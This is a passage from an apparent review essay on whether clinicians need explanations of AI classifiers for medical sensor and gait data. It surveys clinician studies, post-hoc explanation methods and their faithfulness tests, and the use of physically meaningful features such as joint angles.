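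Clinicians and developers often mean different things by transparency. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported getting little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

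People may also ask for different things as they learn more. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a series of workshops with questionnaires before and after. Beforehand, participants stressed knowing the sources and knowing that AI was in use. Afterwards, they mentioned traceability, auditability, human oversight and documentation. The share reporting low trust fell from 20.7% to 9.1%, but only 29 people answered the first questionnaire and 22 the second, and the researchers did not match individuals across the two.

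The survey closest to medical sensing comes from clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that records EEG and measures how nerves and muscles conduct signals. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories, 22 of them physicians. The most common worry was who is responsible when something goes wrong (70%), followed by depending on AI or becoming less able to diagnose without it (63%). About half worried about extra work, such as when they disagree with the AI. Only 25% worried that diagnostic errors would increase.

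In their written comments, staff and patients often tied trust to documented clinical performance, representative training data and agreement with the clinician's judgement. They also mentioned transparency and understanding how the system reaches its conclusions. Some staff had used AI systems that performed badly, which lowered their trust in AI systems generally. Department heads passed the survey on, so the staff response rate is unknown, and staff with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

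The wish for a system that agrees with clinicians can conflict with calibrated trust. Clinicians who trust a system because it agrees with them will trust it most in cases they would have judged the same way without it, and when both are wrong, they will mistake the agreement for confirmation.

The interviews and surveys partly support premise 2. Clinicians ask to understand a classifier's outputs, but they ask at least as persistently for evidence of performance, something they can act on and clarity about who is responsible. Even perfect explanations of the outputs would meet only some of these requests.

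### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

Several studies found that people readily accepted AI output, although Premise 2 also assumes that clinicians hold back from systems they cannot follow. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), healthcare professionals working on cardiac risk used AI summaries of patients' data to help prepare physical activity plans. They rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average, and those who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans. Many worried about relying too much on automation, and one warned against putting "all of our confidence" into the summaries.

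*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they followed the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This result may not apply to classifiers trained on raw signals, because consultation advice is easier to weigh than a bare label from a motion sensor.

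The most direct evidence about bare labels comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to an experimental drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

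The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were uninformative. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Effectiveness is the difference between these rates, so the correct rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

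| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and believed the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked.

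Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the 30 others. At a recovery rate of 70%, the physician would see about 16 treated patients recover in one group and about 8 in the other. This difference comes entirely from how many patients were treated, but it is easy to mistake for a difference in how well the drug works. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so there were very few to compare with the treated ones.

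Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. The average reliability rating was 3.65 out of 5. Neither their ratings nor their attitudes predicted how often they gave the drug or how far they followed the labels. A larger sample might have revealed a weak connection, but this result is a reason for caution about studies that measure only trust ratings, including the Spanish one.

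The experiments gave physicians an unusually hard task, because they had no medical history and no prior knowledge of the disease or the drug. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested, and they may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could then have been sensible, but they argue that the physicians should still have based their ratings of effectiveness on the recoveries they saw. No group received the same labels from a human source, so the experiments cannot show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same team, internet users made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

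Dunker and colleagues cite evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after a single error but make allowances for a human who errs. The two findings may be compatible, because some errors are easier to see than others. A therapist who has just watched a patient lean forward will notice at once if the classifier reports no compensation. The physicians in the experiments could not recognise any single label as wrong and had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients.

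In the clinic, a therapist can compare an output with the movement it describes. When a patient wears a sensor at home, no one may be watching, and an error can go unnoticed for weeks. Premise 2 is more plausible for the clinic than for home monitoring, where there is at least as much reason to worry that clinicians will accept wrong outputs as that they will reject right ones.

### Is explanation necessary?

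Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether a clinician may use a classifier that has performed well in careful tests if nobody can follow how it reaches its results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

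Alex London, an ethicist, is the most prominent defender of using black-box systems. He argues that medicine already depends on treatments that nobody fully understands, including drugs such as paracetamol, metformin and some antidepressants. Evidence from trials justifies prescribing them, and London argues that such evidence has often been more dependable than theories about mechanisms. He concludes that a black box that has passed rigorous tests should be as acceptable as a drug that has done so, and that a hospital exposes patients to avoidable harm if it prefers a less accurate system because it is easier to understand.

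The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related position that they call computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a black box's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, a record of successful use and expert knowledge. They add that being justified in believing a result is not enough for a doctor to act on it, because that decision also depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

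Critics reply that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to other hospitals, but a classifier may fail in a different hospital in the same city. One article in the review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand made many images unusable. The gap between Zech and colleagues' results in New York and Indiana is another example.

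Blackman and Veerapen answer this well by pointing out that a hospital can catch such failures by examining the model's training data and tests. A clinician can compare a patient's age or ethnicity with those of the people in that data, just as a doctor can check whether a drug trial included patients like this one. An explanation also doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, because a wrong output can come with a reasonable-sounding explanation.

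Another argument that explanation is necessary applies even if models work well in new settings. A clinician treats one patient at a time and must be able to contest a particular output and answer for the decision. Average accuracy is little help with this. If a classifier labels a movement "compensation" with a probability of 0.87, a therapist who disagrees has nothing further to check. If the output also shows that the trunk moved 12 centimetres forward, the therapist can compare this with the video and may find that the system tracked a loose shirt instead of the trunk.

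Physicians take responsibility for their decisions seriously, as the title of *It's still 100% on me* (2026) suggests. The physicians in this study discussed how AI tools could fit with their legal liability. They wanted the tools to help them explain their own reasoning to patients. They also wanted to keep consulting colleagues and documenting what they agreed, to have contact details for a trusted human source, and to be able to ask for help or give feedback on the tool's performance. One wanted any audit of a questionable recommendation to go to someone with more expertise in the field. Many of these requests concern people and procedures, and a hospital could meet them for a black box too.

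A defender of black boxes can add that a clinician can contest an output without knowing how the model produced it. After an irregular-pulse alert from a watch, a doctor records an ECG. In unclear cases, a therapist can ask the patient to repeat the movement. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanation assume that the unexplained system makes decisions by itself or that the clinician uses nothing else. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but a clinician who uses a black box as one piece of evidence among others still makes the decision and can defend it with the other evidence.

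Clinicians may also be able to judge individual outputs without an explanation of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 272 people made decisions with help from an AI, using one of five descriptions of its performance. People made better decisions when told how the AI had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, though they did not report understanding the system any better. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. For the cup movements, a message about similar cases might read "correct in 11 of the 20 most similar past movements". This method requires past cases with known answers and a measure of similarity that picks out the right ones. It would be of little help for a patient whose movements are unlike any in those cases.

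In the experiments of Vinas and colleagues, physicians had independent evidence against the AI's labels, but most did not use it. This is a problem for the defence of black boxes, because a clinician's presence does not ensure that anyone will correct a wrong output. But it does not show that explanations would have helped, since a plausible reason for each label might have made the physicians believe it even more firmly.

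Much of the dispute is therefore about premise 4, that being able to follow a system helps clinicians tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Experiments that add explanations to AI advice can test this premise directly, but philosophical argument cannot settle it. Even if explanations turn out to help, the case for a reliable black box is strong where its outputs are easy to check independently, as when an ECG can confirm a watch alert. The case is weaker for a wrist sensor worn at home, where the clinician may have only the output.

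### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make systems it classes as high-risk transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These systems include many AI-based medical devices. Developers must also supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and known limitations. Vinas and colleagues note that, under the Act, humans are expected to oversee the outputs and validate or reject them.

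These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from devices such as ECG machines. A classifier that diagnoses patients from such signals therefore generally counts as a medical device, even if it explains its output.

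## Explanations computed after training

A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of a model's output, computed by a separate method after training. The classifier doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy, and the therapist can examine more than a label and a probability. According to Premise 3, these explanations let clinicians follow a black box. That is true only if the explanation matches what the classifier computed and the clinician can understand it.

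Three families of methods are common for time-series recordings. Relevance maps and Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Counterfactual methods change the input until the output changes.

### Relevance maps

A relevance map scores each number in the input for its contribution to the output. Software usually displays the scores as colours along the signal.

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. It is the change in the output *S* divided by a small change in one reading *x*ᵢ, with all the other readings held fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is the two weights. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the recording, so each recording gets its own map of gradients.

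Gradients can miss the main reason for an output. Suppose a classifier's output for "compensation" rises as the trunk leans forward, but levels off near 1 at 10 centimetres. If a patient leans 20 centimetres, a slightly larger or smaller lean barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero even though the lean is the whole reason for the output. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by moving in small steps from a baseline, such as an upright trunk, to the actual recording. It multiplies the average gradient along the way by the total change in the reading, which attributes the rise over the first 10 centimetres to the lean.

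Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Each unit in the network passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer distributes the output over the individual readings. Some readings get negative scores, which means they counted against the label.

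*On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to walking data from 132 patients with lower-body disorders and 62 healthy people. Each input had 606 values, which recorded force in three directions under each foot at 101 points in time. The maps showed evidence for a label in warm colours and against it in cool ones.

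### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are inputs. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a child has a certain walking disorder from the knee angle and the ankle angle:

| Inputs the model has | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Knee angle only | 0.50 |
| Ankle angle only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

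How much an input adds depends on when it arrives. If the knee comes first, it raises the output from 0.20 to 0.50, and the ankle then raises it to 0.80, so each adds 0.30. If the ankle comes first, it adds 0.10 and the knee adds 0.50. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- Knee: (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40
- Ankle: (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20

Together they make 0.60, exactly the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither.

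The knee angle alone adds 0.30 and the ankle angle alone adds 0.10. The other 0.20 of the 0.60 total appears only when the model has both angles, and the method splits it equally between them. A therapist might want to know that the combination mattered, but cannot tell this from "knee 0.40, ankle 0.20".

With more inputs, the average runs over every possible order. For 48 sensor channels there are about 280 trillion combinations of present and absent channels, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample. They also need a way to leave an input out, since most models cannot run with one missing. They usually fill the gap with values from other recordings, which can combine one child's knee data with another child's ankle data in a way that matches no real leg. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that people can exploit such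 unrealistic inputs to manipulate SHAP's results, and that the recommended remedy is to keep them out of the calculation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the recording that gets a different label, with as little alteration as possible. Chukwu and colleagues compute one for a patient whose squat the classifier has labelled incorrect:

1. Among the recordings that the classifier labels as correct squats, the program finds the one most similar to the patient's. This is the guide.
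2. It creates a mask, with a number *m* between 0 and 1 for every channel at every moment. Each new reading is (1 − *m*) × the patient's reading + *m* × the guide's reading. If the patient's reading is 0.4, the guide's is 0.8 and *m* is 0.25, the new reading is 0.5.
3. It adjusts the mask until the classifier gives the blended recording a high probability of being a correct squat. Penalties keep the mask small and prevent it from jumping between one moment and the next.
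4. The differences that remain between the original and the blend are the explanation.

A counterfactual describes what would change the classifier's output, which may differ from what would improve the squat. If the program changes channels independently, it may produce a movement that no leg can make. A physiotherapist can ask a patient to squat differently, but some counterfactuals have no practical use. In *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023) computed them for models that predict epileptic seizures, but found them irrelevant because patients cannot change their brain dynamics.

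### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed and plausible if it convinces its reader. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as reporting what the model does, as opposed to what a human would do with the same input. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier recognises a patient by an unusual arm swing, a map that highlights the trunk may look sensible to a therapist but be wrong. A faithful map would highlight the arm, which would look odd but give the therapist a useful warning about the classifier.

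Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of faithfulness. They took networks trained on photographs and other images, replaced the trained weights with random ones from the output layer down, and recomputed the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change completely. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which measures relevance in a late layer and projects it back onto the input. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps whatever the weights were.

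After the researchers randomised several of the network's layers, the integrated gradients map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken up. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for an explanation. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

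Another version of the test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, even though these networks had learned no real connection between a digit's shape and its label.

These results depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass. A photograph of one bird on a plain background has little else for a map to highlight, so maps of good and bad networks look alike. Even a map that passes, and so depends on the network's weights, can misrepresent how the network uses them.

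Deletion tests check the scores more directly. A program replaces the readings one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records how the output falls. It then repeats the process starting with the lowest-scored. If replacing the top ten readings lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.40, and replacing the bottom ten lowers it only to 0.85, the difference at that step is 0.45. The average difference over all steps is the degradation score, which ranges from −1 to 1.

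Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked this test on generated signals of 150 readings. Each signal contained a pattern at a known position, such as a pulse or a wave, whose size or length depended on the class. The degradation score correlated only weakly with how well the maps located the pattern, and the two measures often disagreed about which class had the better explanations.

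One possible reason is that a network may need only part of a pattern. If the wave lasts 60 readings and the network decides from 20 of them, a faithful map highlights those 20 and scores poorly at locating the wave. Another possible reason is that replacing readings can make the input unrealistic. An accelerometer at rest reads 1 g, so setting all three axes of a raw recording to zero simulates a wrist in free fall, and the output may drop because the input is unusual. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such choices.

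Slijepcevic and colleagues also compared their maps with a statistical analysis of where the patient groups' force curves differed, and asked an experienced clinician to interpret the maps. The maps did well on both checks, which shows that the highlighted regions differ between groups and make clinical sense. This is closer to plausibility, because a network could still ignore one of those regions altogether.

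### What a highlighted stretch of acceleration leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful map only marks parts of the input, so its usefulness depends on what the reader can see there. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a network that detects left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The network's map should highlight the QRS complex, where a cardiologist would look for the fault.

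Suppose a saliency map highlights 0.4 seconds of forward acceleration recorded at a stroke patient's wrist. The patient may have been reaching, leaning or turning the hand over. The therapist can't tell from the map which of these happened, or whether the acceleration was too high, too low or too jerky. To find out, the therapist would need a video of the same moment, and would then be judging the movement from the video.

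Clinicians who can read a signal cannot always make sense of an explanation that highlights parts of it. Pinto and colleagues trained seizure-prediction models on EEG from 40 patients and discussed explanations of them with ten data scientists and ten clinicians. When shown the stretches of EEG that had led a neural network to predict a seizure, the clinicians found no pattern in them. Neurologists cannot tell several minutes ahead that a seizure is coming, so they had no familiar pattern to look for. The network also predicted very few seizures, so there may have been little to find.

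Chukwu and colleagues tried to make counterfactuals easier to read by grouping the channels. Each of the eight sensors sits over a different leg muscle and records acceleration and rotation. An ordinary counterfactual might change the vertical acceleration at the right thigh, one rotation axis at the left calf and a dozen other channels, regardless of which ones belong together. The team formed 16 groups, one for acceleration and one for rotation at each muscle.

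Their program estimates Shapley values for the channels, scores each group by its most important channel, and keeps the top 80% of groups. Each group it keeps then gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its part of the mask. A penalty pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, so that whole groups drop out.

| | Channel by channel | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that reached the intended label | 90.0% | 94.7% |
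| Groups changed, of 16 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Channels changed, of 48 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Distance from the original recording | 45.8 | 50.8 |

The grouped version makes fewer changes, but it still changes half of the groups on average and moves slightly further from the patient's own recording. A stricter version changed only 5.2 groups on average and succeeded 88.7% of the time.

A group such as "rotation at the right hamstring" is more informative than a channel number because it names a body part, but it does not give the direction of the fault or its size in degrees. The researchers also interpret the changes as advice about muscles, such as tensing the hamstrings less when straightening the knee. But motion sensors record how the thigh moves, and several muscles can produce the same movement. The dataset includes recordings of the muscles' electrical activity, but the team did not use them.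 They have not yet shown their counterfactuals to physiotherapists, though other researchers have tried counterfactuals with stroke therapists.

### When clinicians expected the ankle and the model used the knee

A clinician can read a relevance map much more easily if the input consists of joint angles. In *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022) tested this with recordings of 257 children with cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by early brain injury. Their neural network used joint angles and floor forces to sort 355 affected legs into four walking patterns. Grad-CAM then coloured the curves in the clinic's usual gait report.

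Two gait specialists, with 29 and 7 years of experience, examined the maps for eight children. The researchers had selected children whose left leg the network had classified correctly, but did not tell the specialists this. Of the 16 legs, the specialists found the explanation plausible for six and suspicious for eight, and disagreed about the other two. They found it suspicious for four of the eight left legs.

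The clearest conflict concerned true equinus, in which the child walks on the toes with the ankle pointing down. The specialists expected the map to highlight the ankle angle seen from the side, the main sign of the pattern, but the network relied on the knee and hip instead. In general, the specialists lost more confidence when a region they expected was missing from the map than when an unexpected one appeared.

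Much of the problem seems to lie in what the specialists expected. The network only had to tell true equinus apart from three other patterns, not describe it. The ankle also points down in one of these, jump gait. But children with any of the other three patterns walk with bent knees and hips, while those with true equinus can straighten theirs, so the knee is a good way to separate true equinus from the rest. The labels also came from a procedure based on both the ankle and the knee. Rind and colleagues likewise conclude that the specialists expected the network to use every characteristic feature of a pattern, but it used only some of them.

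The network could still fail outside this dataset. It was trained only on affected legs, and a healthy leg also straightens at the knee and hip. If the network gives little weight to the ankle, it might label a healthy leg as true equinus. The specialists' suspicion would then be justified, even though every left leg they saw had the right label.

We also cannot rule out a fault in the explanation. The network received 14 curves joined end to end, and each position in its last convolutional layer draws on 31 neighbouring points. Those points can come from two different joints near the boundary between curves. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, but that test used images, and Rind and colleagues did not report a faithfulness test on their own network. A direct check would be to replace the ankle curve of a child with true equinus with one from a child with crouch gait and see whether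 the output changes, then do the same with the knee curve.

The specialists could not tell from the map alone which of these explanations was right. It led them to distrust several correct classifications, and because the sample contained no wrong ones, the study could not test whether the map would help them catch an error. Both specialists, who were co-authors and had helped design the system, still considered such displays essential for gaining trust. The senior one described a sensible way to use them. He first classified the gait from the curves, ignoring the colours, and then compared his reasons with the map.

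### Two explanations for one alert

Explanation methods can also give different results. In the knee and ankle example, the Shapley value of the ankle is 0.20. A deletion test would give it 0.30, because the output falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when the ankle is removed. A method that adds each input on its own would give it 0.10. All three figures are faithful to the model, but each measures a different quantity.

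Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they thought of disagreements between explanation methods. The clinicians saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's deterioration alarm. It showed them correct warnings for two patients, each with the three main factors behind the warning according to two methods. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, and the other did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

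The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the warnings were accurate. A senior nurse would take any alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and then work out what was wrong with the patient. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew.

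This attitude is reasonable in intensive care, where a nurse can reach the bedside in seconds and the response to most alerts is the same. It would be harder to defend for a sensor worn at home. The attitude also suggests that the explanations had little effect on whether the clinicians accepted a warning. Because every warning in the exercise was right, the study cannot show whether conflicting explanations would have helped them notice a wrong one.

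The clinicians also tended to judge explanations by plausibility. One doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". But the model made its prediction hours before the alarm and may have relied on something other than the vital sign that eventually triggered it, so an explanation that looked wrong to the doctor could have been faithful to the model.

### Objections, and the use of explanations to find faults

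In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations for important decisions, because such explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which.

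Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that it may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model could reproduce a gait classifier's outputs from the patient's age even if the classifier didn't use age.

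Relevance maps have a different weakness, in her view, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps explaining why a photograph of a husky might be labelled "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute" were almost identical. When something goes wrong, the developer has to troubleshoot both the black box and the explanation.

Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to a second model that imitates the first. A Shapley value describes only how the output changes on average as inputs are added, and that description can be exactly true. Like any summary, it leaves a great deal out. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on experts whose stated reasons often differ from how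 they reached their judgement. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed, which is a modest but real kind of understanding.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations can reveal how a model behaves in general but deny, on practical grounds, that explanations can support a decision about one patient. A clinician looking at a single heat map has only intuition to judge whether it makes sense. Even a faithful account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is correct. They recommend rigorous validation instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. Experiments with heat maps and written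 explanations have since tested this on doctors.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection is strongest for images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or something else there. But if an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, the clinician knows what it refers to and can judge whether it is relevant. On this view, raw acceleration has the same problem as pixels, while joint angles largely avoid it. The gait specialists' experience shows, however, that even a readable explanation can mislead.

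Both sides agree more about developers' use of explanations. Ghassemi herself recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to discard implausible models before an expensive clinical trial. The maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find a fault in this way by drawing their attention to the letters on chest X-rays.

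Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, made a similar discovery with a network that separates healthy from abnormal EEG. They ran the network in reverse to generate a typical signal for each class, and they trained a much smaller network to imitate it, whose filters could all be displayed. Both methods showed an unexpected difference between the classes in very slow activity, below 0.5 cycles per second. They then checked the recordings and found that this activity was stronger at the front of the head in healthy people. It could be a new sign of brain health, but electrodes there also pick up eye movements, so the finding needs further tests.

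Pinto and colleagues used an explanation of one patient's seizure-prediction model to find and test a possible flaw. Five of the model's seven features involved gamma activity, which is very fast and hard to record through the scalp, and clinicians suspected that the model was picking up muscle activity instead. The team retrained it on one frequency band at a time. Before one seizure, all the bands worked about equally well. Before another, most of the outputs rose and fell in a similar way, but the alarms differed, with more false alarms from the two slowest bands and none from gamma. The team took the similarities as evidence against muscle activity. That evidence is indirect, because the retrained models may work differently from the original and the team had no video to check for jerks. But the explanation had led to a specific suspicion that they could test, and they concluded that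 the purpose of explanation was to improve the model rather than to justify its decisions.

Developers can also miss faults when they rely on explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on a spurious pattern. A developer can compensate by looking at hundreds of maps, altering inputs and retraining the model, but a therapist who has one patient and one map can't do any of this during an appointment. The usefulness of explanations to developers is therefore little evidence that they help clinicians understand a black box.

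## Joint angles and other measurements with physical meaning

The other remedy in premise 3 is to build a classifier on measurements that clinicians already understand. A therapist who reads that the elbow bent to 127 degrees can look at the patient and disagree, which nobody can do with a window of acceleration readings. But the remedy only works if the measurements are accurate, and software has to compute them from the same sensors and cameras, often using a neural network.

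### What counts as physically meaningful

A physically meaningful feature describes a property of the body, can be checked with another instrument, and is already part of how clinicians reason. Some common features meet all three conditions, but others may not.

| Feature | Property of the body? | Another instrument | Do clinicians reason with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow angle (degrees) | Yes | Goniometer | Yes |
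| Gait speed (m/s) | Yes | Stopwatch and measured walkway | Yes |
| Heart-rate variability (ms) | Yes | ECG, if the figure came from a pulse sensor | Some specialists |
| Jerk (m/s³) | Yes | Motion capture, with difficulty | Rarely; they judge smoothness |
| Spectral entropy (no unit) | No | None | Rarely |

Elbow angle and gait speed are clear examples of measurements with physical meaning. Therapists measure elbow angle with a goniometer, a protractor with two long arms, and they know what a change in walking speed means. *Dissociation Between Instrumented Mobility and Self-Reported Function*, which follows people aged 70 or older after a knee replacement, treats a change of 0.05 m/s as small and 0.10 m/s as substantial.

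Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, measured for instance as the standard deviation of those times. A cardiologist can check a watch's figure against an ECG. But the figure depends on breathing, posture and the length of the recording, so a value of 40 milliseconds means little unless those are known.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and researchers use it to measure how smooth a movement is. It is a real property of a moving hand, but it is hard to measure from video because software must take differences between successive positions three times, which magnifies small errors. A smooth 30-centimetre reach that lasts one second has a jerk of at most 18 m/s³. At 30 frames a second, random position errors of only one millimetre would produce a false jerk of about 120 m/s³. Developers therefore smooth the positions first, and the result depends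 heavily on how much they smooth.

Jose and colleagues measured smoothness in a way that is easier to check. They counted movement units, which are rises in hand speed of at least 20 mm/s with peaks at least 150 ms apart. The count depends on these thresholds, but a therapist can see the peaks on a speed curve and compare them with the patient's hesitations.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a signal's power is spread over different frequencies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a signal with all its power at one frequency scores 0, and one with equal power at every frequency scores 1. A steady tremor lowers the entropy of a wrist signal, so the feature may well help a classifier. A loose strap can raise it, though, and no second instrument can show whether a given value reflects the tremor or the strap. Entropy does have some clinical meaning for anaesthetists, because some of their monitors display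 an entropy index of the EEG as a guide to how deeply a patient is unconscious.

### Computing an elbow angle from three points

Suppose a camera system has located a patient's shoulder at (0, 30), elbow at (0, 0) and wrist at (20, 15), in centimetres. The angle at the elbow follows from the two lines that meet there:

1. The line from elbow to shoulder is (0, 30), with a length of 30. The line from elbow to wrist is (20, 15), with a length of √(20² + 15²) = 25.
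2. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 0 × 20 + 30 × 15 = 450.
3. Dividing by the two lengths gives 450 / (30 × 25) = 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle.
4. The angle with a cosine of 0.6 is 53.1 degrees.

Clinicians usually count from a straight arm, so they would call this 180 − 53.1 = 126.9 degrees of flexion.

If the software places the wrist 2 centimetres too high, at (20, 17), the angle becomes 49.6 degrees, a change of 3.5 degrees even though the arm has not moved. The size of the change depends on the direction of the error and the length of the limb. An error of 2 centimetres along the line of the forearm would not change the angle, but the same error at right angles to the forearm would change it by 4.6 degrees. On a child's forearm of 15 centimetres, that sideways error would change the angle by 7.6 degrees.

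With early depth cameras, errors in joint position can cause large errors in joint angles. Liao, Vakanski and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Computational Approaches for Evaluation of Rehabilitation Exercises*, cite a test of the second Kinect, a games camera that many rehabilitation researchers adopted. The camera's typical error was 3.4 centimetres for joint displacements and 24.6 degrees for joint angles.

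### Angles from inertial sensors

Software calculates a joint angle by working out the orientations of two neighbouring body segments and taking the difference, because an inertial sensor does not record where the joint is. In the example, the upper arm points straight down and the forearm points 126.9 degrees away from that direction, so the elbow is flexed by 126.9 degrees.

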